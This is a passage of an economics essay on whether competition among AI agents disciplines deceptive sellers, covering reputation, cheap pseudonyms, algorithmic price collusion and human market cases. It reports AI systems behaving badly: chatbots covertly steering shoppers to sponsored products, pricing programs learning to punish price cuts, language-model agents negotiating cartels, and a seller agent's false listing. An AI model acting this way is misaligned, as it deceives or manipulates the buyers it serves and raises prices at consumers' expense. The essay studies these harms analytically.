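Fierce competition can weaken this restraint, because a lower margin makes cheating more attractive. If rivals force the margin down to 50 cents, the threshold drops to $4.50, and if they force it to zero, all cheating is profitable. Klein and Leffler concluded that buyers have to pay more than the usual competitive price to get reliable quality, and they compared the extra to "protection money". This premium attracts new sellers. Since buyers distrust anyone who charges less, sellers compete for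 the premium by spending on things that lose their value if the seller's reputation is ruined, such as advertising and expensive shopfronts. This spending works like a deposit that the seller forfeits by cheating.

The threshold also depends on how patient the agent is. A discount factor of 0.9 fits the earlier example of an agent with a 10% chance of removal each month. If an owner replaced half its agents every month, and each agent maximised only the earnings from its own lifetime, the discount factor would be 0.5 and the threshold only $2. The owner has a reason to be more patient than its agents because it keeps the firm's name after they are gone. But this helps only if the owner considers complaints as well as sales when deciding which agents to copy.

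Buyers' agents could make the biggest difference to detection. Klein and Leffler assumed that all buyers hear about every cheat. If only one cheat in four is detected, the expected loss falls from $18 to $4.50. If agents test what they receive and share the results, so that nine cheats in ten are detected, the expected loss rises to $16.20. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) models how one buyer's inspections and purchases inform the next buyer in this way.

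### Sellers who change their names

Klein and Leffler also assumed that a seller caught cheating can't start again in the same market under a new name. That was reasonable for a shop with a lease and a sign, but an AI agent can open a new seller account in minutes.

Suppose a new identity costs $5 and buyers treat its holder like any other seller. A seller caught cheating can buy a new name and keep its future margins, so being caught costs it at most $5. Every cheat worth between $5 and $18 becomes profitable, and the seller can keep repeating them under new names. Better detection doesn't solve this, because buyers can't connect the new name to the old one.

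Buyers can protect themselves by distrusting newcomers, as Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. If a new seller earns nothing for its first ten periods, changing names costs the $5 plus about $11.70 in lost margins, which makes most of those cheats unprofitable again. But honest newcomers also lose the $11.70. Friedman and Resnick proved that when names are free and a few participants are malicious or make mistakes, no arrangement can sustain much more cooperation than distrusting newcomers does.

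A platform could answer this objection by charging $18 for each identity, which would restore the original threshold. But an honest seller's business is worth only $20 in this example ($2 now and $18 later), so a slightly smaller seller would stay out of the market. Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person a single identifier per market, which could be kept separate from the person's legal name. This kind of verification answers the objection where it works, but somebody has to set and enforce the rule, and competition among sellers won't do that.

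### Who controls the buyer's agent

Collison says that much of his argument depends on agents being on the consumer's side, which they may not be. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that shoppers bring from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. A platform's own agent is convenient and has better access to the platform's data, but it may steer shoppers towards whatever earns the platform the most. Providers may also fund agents through advertising.

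Steering of this kind can be very effective. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. Among people who used a search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. Among those who used a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% did. Warnings and "Sponsored" labels reduced this only to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment shows how much influence over people's choices an agent's owner could sell. It doesn't show that people ended up with worse books, since the sponsored ones were selected at random and people were about as willing to keep them.

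Collison replies that agents loyal to the consumer will probably win customers from the rest. This extends the argument for competition to the market for agents, and it depends on people noticing disloyalty. Fewer than one in four of the people the chatbot openly tried to persuade reported any bias, and people who used the chatbots were more satisfied than those who used the search engine. A disloyal agent could therefore do well in a market where customers chose agents by how satisfied they were.

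The reply also depends on stores letting outside agents in. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser that shops on Amazon for its users, as Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) report in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*. A judge blocked the browser, but an appeals court overturned that order in August 2026, reasoning that the user is the one visiting the store. The case continues, and if Amazon wins, shoppers there may have to use Amazon's own agent.

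### Qualities that an agent can't measure

Even a loyal agent must choose on some basis, and it can compare price, delivery time and star ratings more easily than the comfort of a chair or the patience of a repair service. If millions of agents choose by the measurable features, sellers will neglect the others, as in Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model. Shahidi and colleagues add that people often can't say what they want, so they may not tell the agent that comfort matters.

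Repeat purchase provides a partial answer. Klein and Leffler meant their argument for qualities that are hard to put in a contract, such as the taste of a hamburger. Nobody has to measure the taste, because a customer who dislikes it doesn't come back. An agent can ask its principal how a purchase turned out, remember the answer and pass it on. It might also notice preferences that its principal never mentioned, as when a home buyer keeps returning to houses with large windows.

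Competition restrains sellers of hamburgers better than sellers of roofs. Klein and Leffler found that sellers are less tempted to cheat when customers buy again soon, and a roof's defects may take twenty years to appear. Reports from other buyers help with slow failures, but only after someone has had one.

### Where the predictions differ

Both views predict deception in markets where buyers can't check what they get, so finding lies there doesn't favour either. They differ about what happens when buyers get loyal agents. If competition restrains extraction, sellers' income from hidden fees and forgotten subscriptions should fall, even if their own agents stay as ruthless as before. Some of that income should reappear in higher advertised prices, as it did in Huang and Xiao's simulation. On the selection view, sellers' agents should find new ways to extract the money about as fast as buyers'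 agents block the old ones. Gabaix and Laibson give this some support, since they thought customers gradually learn to avoid each hidden fee but firms keep inventing others.

The two views also differ about the effect of time. In the simplest version of the selection argument, agents behave worse the longer they compete. If reputation works, agents should behave better over time in markets where they keep the same names and customers return, because cheats lose their buyers and honest agents eventually earn more. Experiments can check this directly. People outside the sale should not see this improvement. For example, an agent looking for cheap coffee has no reason to ask about pesticides unless its principal cares about them.

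A simple test, based on the contact database that passed as a product scraper, would keep the selling agent and its instructions the same but let buyers remember and tell each other which tools failed to answer their questions. If competition restrains extraction, the false listing should stop selling within a few rounds, and it should start selling again if the seller can reopen under a new name for almost nothing.

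## The view that agents will stop competing

Many competition economists doubt that sellers will keep competing. Supporters and critics of the selection argument both assume they will, though they disagree about what competition does to buyers. These economists think capable pricing software is more likely to learn that price wars are unprofitable, and that buyers will then overpay even if the sellers are truthful about their products. Competition authorities took up this concern early. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) cites reports on it from the OECD and from British, French and German bodies, all published by 2019.

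The two console shops from the earlier example kept their price at $220 because each expected the other to retaliate against a cut. How well that expectation keeps prices high depends on the number of sellers and how much they care about the future.

### When it pays to leave a price alone

Suppose n identical sellers charge the same high price and split a total profit of P equally in each period. Any one of them can shave its price slightly, take every customer and earn about P, but only once. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody earns anything from that point on. If d is again the value today of a dollar due next period, leaving the price alone is worth

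P/n + d·P/n + d²·P/n + … = (P/n) / (1 − d)

while undercutting is worth P. Collusion is therefore stable when

(P/n) / (1 − d) ≥ P, so d ≥ 1 − 1/n

P cancels out, so the size of the market makes no difference. Two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and eight need 0.875. The minimum rises with the number of sellers because a seller with a smaller share gives up less when it tries to take the whole market.

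The earlier agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is patient enough to collude in a market of up to ten sellers. If owners replaced half their agents every month, only two sellers could collude. The patience that kept sellers honest in Klein and Leffler's argument also keeps prices high here, so a market of patient agents might have accurate listings and inflated prices. An owner who gave agents longer trial periods to make them less short-sighted could also make collusion easier.

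An undercutter can't escape punishment by changing its name, the way a cheat can escape a bad reputation, because a price war hurts every seller in the market. New entrants are a bigger problem for collusion. High profits attract them, and with a discount factor of 0.9, collusion becomes unstable when an eleventh seller joins. The view that agents will stop competing is therefore more plausible for petrol stations and apartment blocks, which are slow and expensive to build, than for software tools that an agent can list in minutes.

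Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee collusion. The same sellers could charge the competitive price forever, since no one gains by charging more while the others stay low. Under a result in game theory called the folk theorem, patient sellers can sustain almost any price between the competitive price and the monopoly price. To collude, sellers who can't talk to each other still need a way to settle on the same high price.

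### Why software might manage it more easily

People are not very good at tacit collusion. According to a 2013 survey of laboratory experiments, they often managed it in markets with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four or more, although some later experiments found more success with three or four.

Software can respond to rivals faster than people can. This raises the discount factor, which covers the time rivals take to respond. Suppose a dollar due in a year is worth 90 cents today. Sellers who change prices once a year can collude in groups of up to ten. If they change prices every day, the discount factor per period is 0.9997, and the formula allows more than 3,000 sellers. That many sellers are unlikely to coordinate without communicating, but impatience would no longer be the obstacle.

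Rivals also have to notice a price cut before they can punish it. If they take k periods, the undercutter collects P in each of them, and the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Three sellers with a discount factor of 0.9 can sustain collusion if they detect a cut within three periods (0.9³ = 0.73) but not if they take four (0.9⁴ = 0.66). A salesperson can hide a price cut from rivals for months, whereas a program that reads rivals' websites every few minutes will find a public one almost at once. Agents that negotiate each price privately with a buyer would make cuts easy to hide again, so fast detection depends on prices staying public.

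However, sellers may not all update their prices equally often. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* models firms that reprice at different frequencies. Under typical assumptions about demand, the faster firm charges less and earns more than the slower one, and each firm has an incentive to choose a different frequency from its rival.

### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

It was long unclear whether software would learn to collude without instructions. The best-known evidence that it can comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market.

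The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table with a score for every price it could charge in every situation, where a situation was the pair of prices that both sellers had charged in the previous round. With 15 possible prices there were 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After each round, the program updated the score of the price it had just used:

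new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + d × best score in the next situation)

The learning rate α determines how much weight new experience gets. The last term makes the scores in the table reflect retaliation. A price cut may bring in money now, but it ends up with a low score if it leads to a situation in which every price has a low score. The programs chose prices at random at first and then relied more and more on their tables.

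Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0% (the competitive level) to 100% (the monopoly level). In their main experiment, with two sellers and a discount factor of 0.95, the average was 85%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, a slower decline than experimenters have usually seen with people.

High profits could mean that the programs had failed to learn that undercutting pays. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round and let the other respond as it had learned to. In a typical case, the programs had settled on a price of 1.78 for a product that cost 1 to supply. The other program cut its price to about 1.54 in the next round, and both prices then climbed back to their old level, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and it reduced the long-run profits of the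 program that made it by 3% to 4% on average. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't punish a price cut, earned little more than competitive profits, as did programs that put little weight on future profits.

This is collusion in the strict sense that economists use. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington in using the word only for high prices that sellers sustain with a scheme of rewards and punishments. The programs' punishment was milder than the one in the formula above, because they never dropped to competitive prices and soon raised their prices again. Permanent retaliation would have worked badly for programs that experiment, since a single random price cut would have started a price war that never ended.

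### How far the simulations carry over

At mid-range settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle down, or around eight years if a round lasted five minutes. But prices began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. To test how much such training would help, Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new opponents. Profits fell from 85% to about 20% on the researchers' scale, so most of what the programs had learned was specific to their old rival. The programs then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original time.

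Another objection is that both sellers used the same method, which may make coordination easier. Calvano and colleagues accept that this needs further study. The assumption may be more realistic than it sounds, since competitors often buy software from the same few suppliers.

The doubts about Q-learning itself are harder to dismiss. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most of this research uses Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms commonly set prices with it, and that Q-learning programs stop colluding if they experiment enough. The information a program uses also matters. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), programs that learn only from the prices they actually charge can keep prices near the monopoly level, while programs that also work out what other prices would have earned end up pricing competitively. A firm with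 good customer data could do that calculation, and would have a reason to if its current program were missing profitable price cuts.

These results weaken the claim that learning software will generally collude, but they don't show that prices will be competitive whenever punishment is absent. *Learning to Charge More* proves that Q-learning sellers can get permanently stuck at high prices without any punishment, because of how their early experiments turned out.

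### High prices without threats

A regulator that allowed only programs that can't retaliate might still fail to solve the problem. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (October 2025) describes why, reporting work by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024).

A no-regret algorithm is a pricing program whose average profit, after many rounds, is at least as high as any single fixed price would have earned against the prices its rival actually charged. A no-swap-regret algorithm is a stricter type that also couldn't have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another. In 2024, the computer scientist Jason Hartline and two graduate students showed that prices become competitive when two sellers both use the stricter type. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues asked what happens when only one seller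 does.

In a simplified case, a customer will pay up to $10 for a product that costs nothing to supply, and buys from the cheaper of two sellers. Each round, seller B charges either $10 or $4.90 with equal probability, regardless of what seller A does. Seller A uses a no-regret algorithm. If A charges $9.99, it makes a sale in half the rounds and earns about $5 a round on average. If it charges $4.89, it always makes the sale but earns only $4.89. A's algorithm therefore settles just below $10. B gets the customer whenever it charges $4.90, and the customer pays about $7.45 on average, whereas ordinary competition would have brought the price close to zero.

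B can't threaten A, because B's prices don't depend on A's. B also has no reason to charge $9.98 all the time, since A's algorithm would learn to undercut it. A is already charging the best price it can against a rival that never responds. In the full version, B spreads its choices over many prices, the two sellers' profits are nearly equal, and neither gains by switching to another algorithm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that the sellers earn at least a fixed share of what a monopoly would earn. The guaranteed share is small, but they calculate that the true share is at least 74%.

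The result also holds when the second seller, B, isn't clever, as B can use any pricing policy that earns it at least as much as random pricing would. Aaron Roth, one of the researchers, told Quanta that "one way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," and that a regulator could therefore hardly ban B's behaviour.

Hartline, who would allow only no-swap-regret algorithms, doesn't accept that this is collusion, because collusion requires two parties and a single seller should be able to refuse. That is a reasonable use of the word. The customer pays $7.45 whatever the term, but the term matters a great deal to a court that has to find someone at fault.

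### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarcer, partly because firms rarely disclose how their software works. The most careful study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examined petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017.

They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software arrived. Simply comparing users with non-users could still mislead, because a station might adopt the software for reasons that also affect its profits, such as a new housing estate nearby. They therefore predicted which stations would adopt it from decisions at the brand's headquarters, which make local adoption more likely but should have little to do with conditions around any one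 station.

Stations without local competitors earned no higher margins after adopting the software. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. In the 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues found that margins in two-station areas rose 28% where both stations adopted the software and did not change where only one did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add about 2 cents to the price.

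Stations with no competitors didn't benefit from the software, which matters more than the size of the effect elsewhere. If the software had merely helped stations judge what drivers would pay, these stations should have benefited too. The pattern is therefore good evidence that the software weakened competition, but much weaker evidence of how. Assad and colleagues inferred from prices which stations used the software and couldn't inspect the programs. The programs might have learned to punish price cuts, as in Calvano's simulations, or reached high prices in some other way. Clark and Ershov, who coauthored the study, also discuss arrangements in which a shared software supplier acts as a hub for collusion among its customers.

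### RealPage and Project Nessie

The largest legal dispute over pricing software centres on a shared supplier. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that helps landlords set rents. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers, alleging that the software let landlords collude to raise rents.

In November, Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court in Tennessee had approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. They cover people who rented homes in properties licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The approval means the court considers the terms fair. According to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website, the companies that settled deny all wrongdoing, and because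 they settled, the court did not decide who was right.

Government cases have also been ending in settlements. In a separate lawsuit in North Carolina, the landlord LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. The property manager Willow Bridge later settled with the US Justice Department in the same lawsuit, according to Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*. None of these settlements establishes that rents were too high or by how much, and the sums reflect the cost and risk of a trial as well as any harm. The landlords are also accused of conspiring through a common supplier, so even a proven case would reveal little about programs that learn to collude by themselves.

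The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made a different allegation against Amazon. Its 2023 complaint describes an algorithm that Amazon called Project Nessie. According to the complaint, as quoted by GeekWire, Nessie identified products on which other online stores were likely to follow a price increase, raised Amazon's price, and kept it there once they had followed. The FTC estimates the extra profit at more than $1 billion. It also alleges that in April 2018 Amazon used Nessie to price over 8 million purchased items, for which customers paid almost $194 million in total, and that Amazon paused the algorithm in 2019 (Insurance Journal, 2023).

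Amazon denies this account. In a statement quoted in Search Engine Land's *Amazon's 'secret ad pricing scheme' revealed in previously redacted documents*, the company said Nessie was meant to stop its price matching from driving some prices so low that they were "unsustainable". Amazon said it ran the program on a subset of products for a few years, then scrapped it because it didn't work as intended. This would make Nessie a defence against something close to destructive undercutting, rather than a way to raise prices at customers' expense, as the FTC alleges. The same program could serve either purpose, and determining which it served would require knowing what the prices were before Nessie raised them.

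No trial has tested either account. A judge in Seattle is due to hear the FTC's case against Amazon, without a jury, from 29 March 2027 (Rhodes, 2026, *Price Fixing*). The two sides filed their latest pretrial papers on 25 November. The arguments Rhodes describes concern Amazon's treatment of sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere, which is a separate allegation from Nessie. The trial date may move, because Amazon and the FTC disagreed in October about whether delays to a related trial in California should push it back (Law360, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*).

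If the FTC is right about Nessie, one seller worked out how its rivals' prices responded to its own and profited from this, while the rivals only had to match its prices. The alleged scheme resembles Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' theory more than Calvano's simulations.

### A law about agreements

US courts have read the Sherman Act, the main law against price fixing, as requiring an agreement between competitors. Two managers from competing firms break the law if they meet and agree to charge $220 for a console. But it is generally lawful for them to keep the price at $220 without communicating, by each watching the other's price and deciding not to cut their own.

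There are good reasons for the distinction. A court can order managers to stop meeting, but it's much less clear what it would order a shop to stop doing if the shop has only noticed that a price cut would start a price war. The court could tell the shop to charge less, but would then have to work out the right price and keep revising it as costs changed. Tolerating tacit collusion also seemed to do little harm, as Calvano and colleagues note, because it was thought to be extremely difficult for people. If software can do it easily, that second reason is weaker, but it's still unclear what a court should order.

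*Learning to Charge More* says that the American cases on pricing algorithms so far fit the traditional model, in which someone can look for an agreement. The RealPage suits fit it because they allege a conspiracy among landlords. The Nessie case fits less well, because the FTC calls the algorithm an "unfair method of competition", a charge that can apply to one company acting without any agreement with other stores.

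Programs like Calvano's would leave even less evidence, because they exchanged no messages and had no instructions to collude. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues raise the possibility that a firm commits itself to a course of action when it deploys an algorithm, so a court might treat a program that punishes price cuts as a threat communicated to rivals. That approach would cover Calvano's programs if investigators could test them, but not a seller that picks its prices at random. By contrast, Ghaemi's *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* describes experiments in which language-model agents with a chat channel negotiated cartels in plain language. They left a record that looks just like an illegal agreement, although no person made the agreement.

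## When has competition lowered standards among people and firms?

Standards have fallen in some competitive human markets. *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) argues that people often blame greed for misconduct that competition spreads. Its five examples are child labour, corruption, very high executive pay, manipulated company earnings and universities' commercial ventures.

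The business owners in his argument would like to behave well, but they will pay less to do so as they get poorer. Suppose a shoemaker who refuses to employ children sells a pair of shoes for $20. The pair costs $16 to make with adult workers and would cost $14 with children, so refusing costs the owner $2 of a possible $6 profit. If rivals hire children and cut their prices to $17, refusing still costs $2, but the possible profit is now only $3, and some owners who had refused will start hiring children. If the price falls to $15, an owner who still refuses loses a dollar on every pair and eventually closes.

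The same reasoning explains why some kinds of corruption spread more easily than others. An importer who bribes a customs officer to reduce a tariff can undercut honest importers, who then have to pay bribes too. If an officer instead demands a bribe for a permit the importer is already entitled to, the bribe raises the importer's costs and gives the importer a reason to report the officer.

Shleifer doubted that customers would stop such practices, since most want cheaper shoes and don't care who makes them. But he expected competition to improve ethics in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and richer societies are willing to pay for better conduct. Such a slow improvement is little help in a market where owners can replace their agents overnight.

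His examples illustrate the mechanism but don't test it, and other economists dispute how general it is. In the model in *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2022), intense competition doesn't change the behaviour of profitable suppliers who care about the consequences of their actions, though it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profits. Thin margins make good behaviour harder to afford, but they also reduce what a seller gains by cheating to win a customer.

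### Garages that pass polluting cars

Vehicle emissions testing in New York State is one such market. Private garages carry out the tests at a price the state fixes, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. They can earn more from a customer's repair business, which can bring in more than $2,000 a year at a gross margin of around 50%. Drivers want their cars to pass, and those whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

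Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage. About 93% of cars passed. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, which means that roughly one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first rival raised it by about three times as much.

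Two comparisons suggest that garages passed more cars because they competed for customers, not because garages close together tested better cars or learned tricks from each other. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Extra rivals also did not raise the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

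A difference in the rules for older and newer cars provides further evidence of cheating. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's diagnostic memory, but this also resets internal checks that the car completes only after more driving. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass inspection with two of these checks incomplete, and newer cars with only one, so the trick worked better on older cars. The effect of rivals appeared in the older cars and was close to zero in the newer ones, which cheating explains much better than honest repairs do.

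New garages reacted more strongly to rivals than established ones did. With no rivals nearby, a new garage was stricter than an established one, and Bennett and colleagues' estimates suggest it became more lenient than established garages only when it had about five rivals within two blocks. The average garage had fewer than two, so their description of new garages as leading the race to the bottom seems too broad.

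The overall effect of one more nearby rival is also small compared with the amount of cheating. Earlier studies of an older tailpipe test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Manufacturers have cheated on emissions too. Volkswagen installed devices that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that links fiercer competition to more cheating among carmakers.

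### Rating agencies and the companies that pay them

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for ratings, but in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made ratings easy to share, rating agencies began charging the companies they rated. Investors, who now read the ratings for free, want them to be accurate. The companies want high ratings because these let them borrow more cheaply.

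Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated credit ratings until Fitch expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but the pace varied by industry. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses these differences to measure how the two older agencies responded.

Ratings from Moody's and S&P rose where Fitch gained market share. A Fitch share 14 percentage points higher went with an increase equivalent to moving about one firm in five up a notch, or one in nine after adjusting for more of the firms' characteristics. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies with a speculative ("junk") rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a safer, investment-grade rating, compared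 with only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share.

Ordinary accounting figures predicted defaults just as well in the industries that Fitch entered as elsewhere, which suggests that defaults there were not simply harder to predict. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation comes from Klein and Leffler's theory that a seller protects its reputation for the sake of future profits. A new rival reduces those profits, and a bad rating may go unnoticed for years because many bonds run for ten or twenty years.

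In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this finding. They re-examined the same market and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after allowing for unobserved features of an industry that might both attract Fitch and raise ratings. The evidence from rating agencies is therefore weaker than the evidence from garages, where several separate checks point to cheating.

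Competition has had mixed effects on government bond ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after a fourth agency, DBRS, gained share. Regulatory pressure also weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

Competition seems to have improved the work of stock analysts. Becker and Milbourn point out two differences from credit rating agencies that may explain this. Investors who use analysts' recommendations pay for them, at least indirectly, and analysts make short-term predictions, so their mistakes soon show.

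### English hospitals under two sets of rules

English hospitals are the most useful comparison because they competed under two sets of rules, and researchers measured quality under both by deaths after heart attacks.

From 1991, local health authorities bought care from hospitals in annual contracts. Hospitals competed on price and waiting times, and buyers knew very little about the quality of treatment. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003) compared hospitals that had more rivals within a 30-minute drive with hospitals that had fewer. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down from 1996 and discouraged it after 1997, so the researchers could also check whether the effect of competition rose and fell with the policy.

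Propper and colleagues found that hospitals in more competitive areas had higher death rates, with the widest gap around 1995, when competition was at its height. Over the whole period, the extra deaths outnumbered the lives saved by better medical technology. Waiting times fell, however. Hospitals seem to have improved what buyers could see while neglecting the rest, much as workers do in Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model. Propper and colleagues caution that hospitals may have improved other services enough to raise quality overall.

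New rules in 2006 let patients choose from at least five hospitals, usually with advice from their family doctor. A booking system showed them waiting times, and a website later added death and infection rates. The government set a fixed price for each procedure, so a hospital could no longer win patients by being cheaper.

This time, stronger competition was associated with fewer deaths. Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, found that the death rate within 30 days of a heart attack, which averaged 13.8%, fell about 0.31 percentage points a year faster where competition was one standard deviation stronger. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011), in *Death by Market Power*, studied about 160 hospitals and found that areas with more competition had higher death rates before the reform but lower ones afterwards. Patients in competitive areas also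 went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

Patients could choose their hospital only for planned treatment, so hospitals weren't competing for heart-attack patients. Cooper and colleagues think competition improved hospital management in general, which also helped emergency patients. Family doctors may also have mattered. A patient rarely needs the same operation twice, but a doctor refers many patients, hears how they got on and can send the next one elsewhere. This gives hospitals the repeat customers that Klein and Leffler's theory requires.

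The comparison can't show that better information alone reversed the effect, because prices, information and who made the choices all changed at about the same time. Fixed prices don't guarantee good results either, as the garages showed.

The level of the price also matters. If a hospital receives £6,000 for an operation that costs £5,000, it can spend up to £1,000 on attracting each extra patient. If the operation costs £6,500, the hospital loses £500 on each extra patient and has no financial reason to attract more. *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe* summarises research by Moscelli and colleagues, which found that after 2006 the quality of hip and knee replacements fell where competition was stronger. The researchers attributed the decline to fixed prices that left hospitals with larger losses on these operations.

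American studies have also had mixed results. *Ways to Improve Hospital Quality*, a commentary on this research, concludes that most well-designed studies find competition improves patients' outcomes.

### Governments that compete for business

Governments may also lower standards to compete. A state that wants a new factory can offer weak pollution rules, and its neighbours may feel they have to match them. John List and Shelby Gerking (2000), in *Regulatory Federalism and Environmental Protection in the United States*, found no general decline in environmental quality after the Reagan administration gave American states more control over environmental policy in the 1980s, a change that should have set off this kind of competition. David Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, found that states responded to how strictly their economic rivals enforced pollution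 laws, but that they tightened enforcement when their rivals did, as well as loosening it.

Standards can also rise through trade. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers accepted them because the market was too large to give up. Once a company had designed a cleaner car, it had less reason to oppose strict rules elsewhere and might gain from them if its rivals weren't ready. In 1990, Congress raised national standards to California's level.

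The effect works best for standards that apply to the product itself. California can refuse to register a car that pollutes too much, but it has much less power over pollution from the factory that made the car. Similarly, a large platform for AI agents could require accurate listings from every seller that wants access to its customers, but it would find it harder to control what those sellers do elsewhere.

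### Does competition change how people behave?

These cases all involve particular industries. Experiments have also tested whether competition makes people behave worse in general, but their results conflict, partly because researchers define both competition and moral behaviour in many ways. In one well-known experiment, people were less willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they traded in a market than when they decided alone.

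Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked many research teams to design an online experiment on the same question: whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 randomly assigned participants. In one, people earned 10 pence for each puzzle they reported solving. In the competitive version, they also received 70 pence if they reported more than a rival, which gave them an extra reason to lie. In another design, people competed for a £10 prize and then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity.

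On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The effect was −0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027), and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person from the competitive groups would behave worse than a random person from the other groups about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

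The results varied much more between designs than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A single experiment on competition, whether with people or AI agents, is therefore a poor guide to the general effect.

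The small average effect is evidence against the idea that competition reliably corrupts people, but much weaker evidence against the selection argument, because nobody in these experiments went bankrupt or copied the winners. In New York, 40% of new garages stopped testing within a year and another 34% in the year after. Even if no mechanic's character changed, testing could have become more lenient as stricter garages left the market.

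### Which conditions do agent markets share?

The garages, rating agencies and hospitals differed in whose business they needed and what those customers could see.

| Market | Whose business the seller needs | What that customer wants and can see | What happened with more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | The driver's | Wants a pass and sees the result | Garages passed more cars that should have failed |
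| Credit ratings | The rated company's | Wants a high rating and sees it | Ratings rose and predicted defaults less well, though the cause is disputed |
| Hospitals in the 1990s | The local health authority's | Sees prices and waiting times but little about treatment | Waits fell and heart-attack deaths rose |
| Hospitals after 2006 | The patient's, usually with a doctor's advice | Sees waiting times and more about treatment, at a fixed price | Heart-attack deaths fell, but some unprofitable operations got worse |

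Competition can lower standards because customers can't see the decline or because they prefer lower standards. Better information helps only with the first problem. The health authorities of the 1990s might have chosen better hospitals if they had known more about treatment, but drivers who knew which garages were lenient about emissions would have gone to them. This limits the argument that buyers' agents will restrain sellers. An agent that compares every garage could protect its principal from overcharging and also find the garage most likely to pass a polluting car.

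The contact database that passed as a product scraper is an example of the first problem, because its buyers, like the health authorities, wanted quality but couldn't see it when they chose. Prices in that market were fixed, as they were for English hospitals after 2006, but fixed prices don't protect buyers when sellers can compete on descriptions that reveal little about quality.

Agents should discover their mistakes more easily than bond investors do. A tool that can't answer a question fails within seconds, whereas a bad credit rating may go unnoticed for years. But someone has to record the failure and pass it on, as family doctors do for their patients. Independent agents could test tools for buyers, but if sellers paid for the tests and could choose the testers, the testers would have the same conflict of interest as rating agencies.

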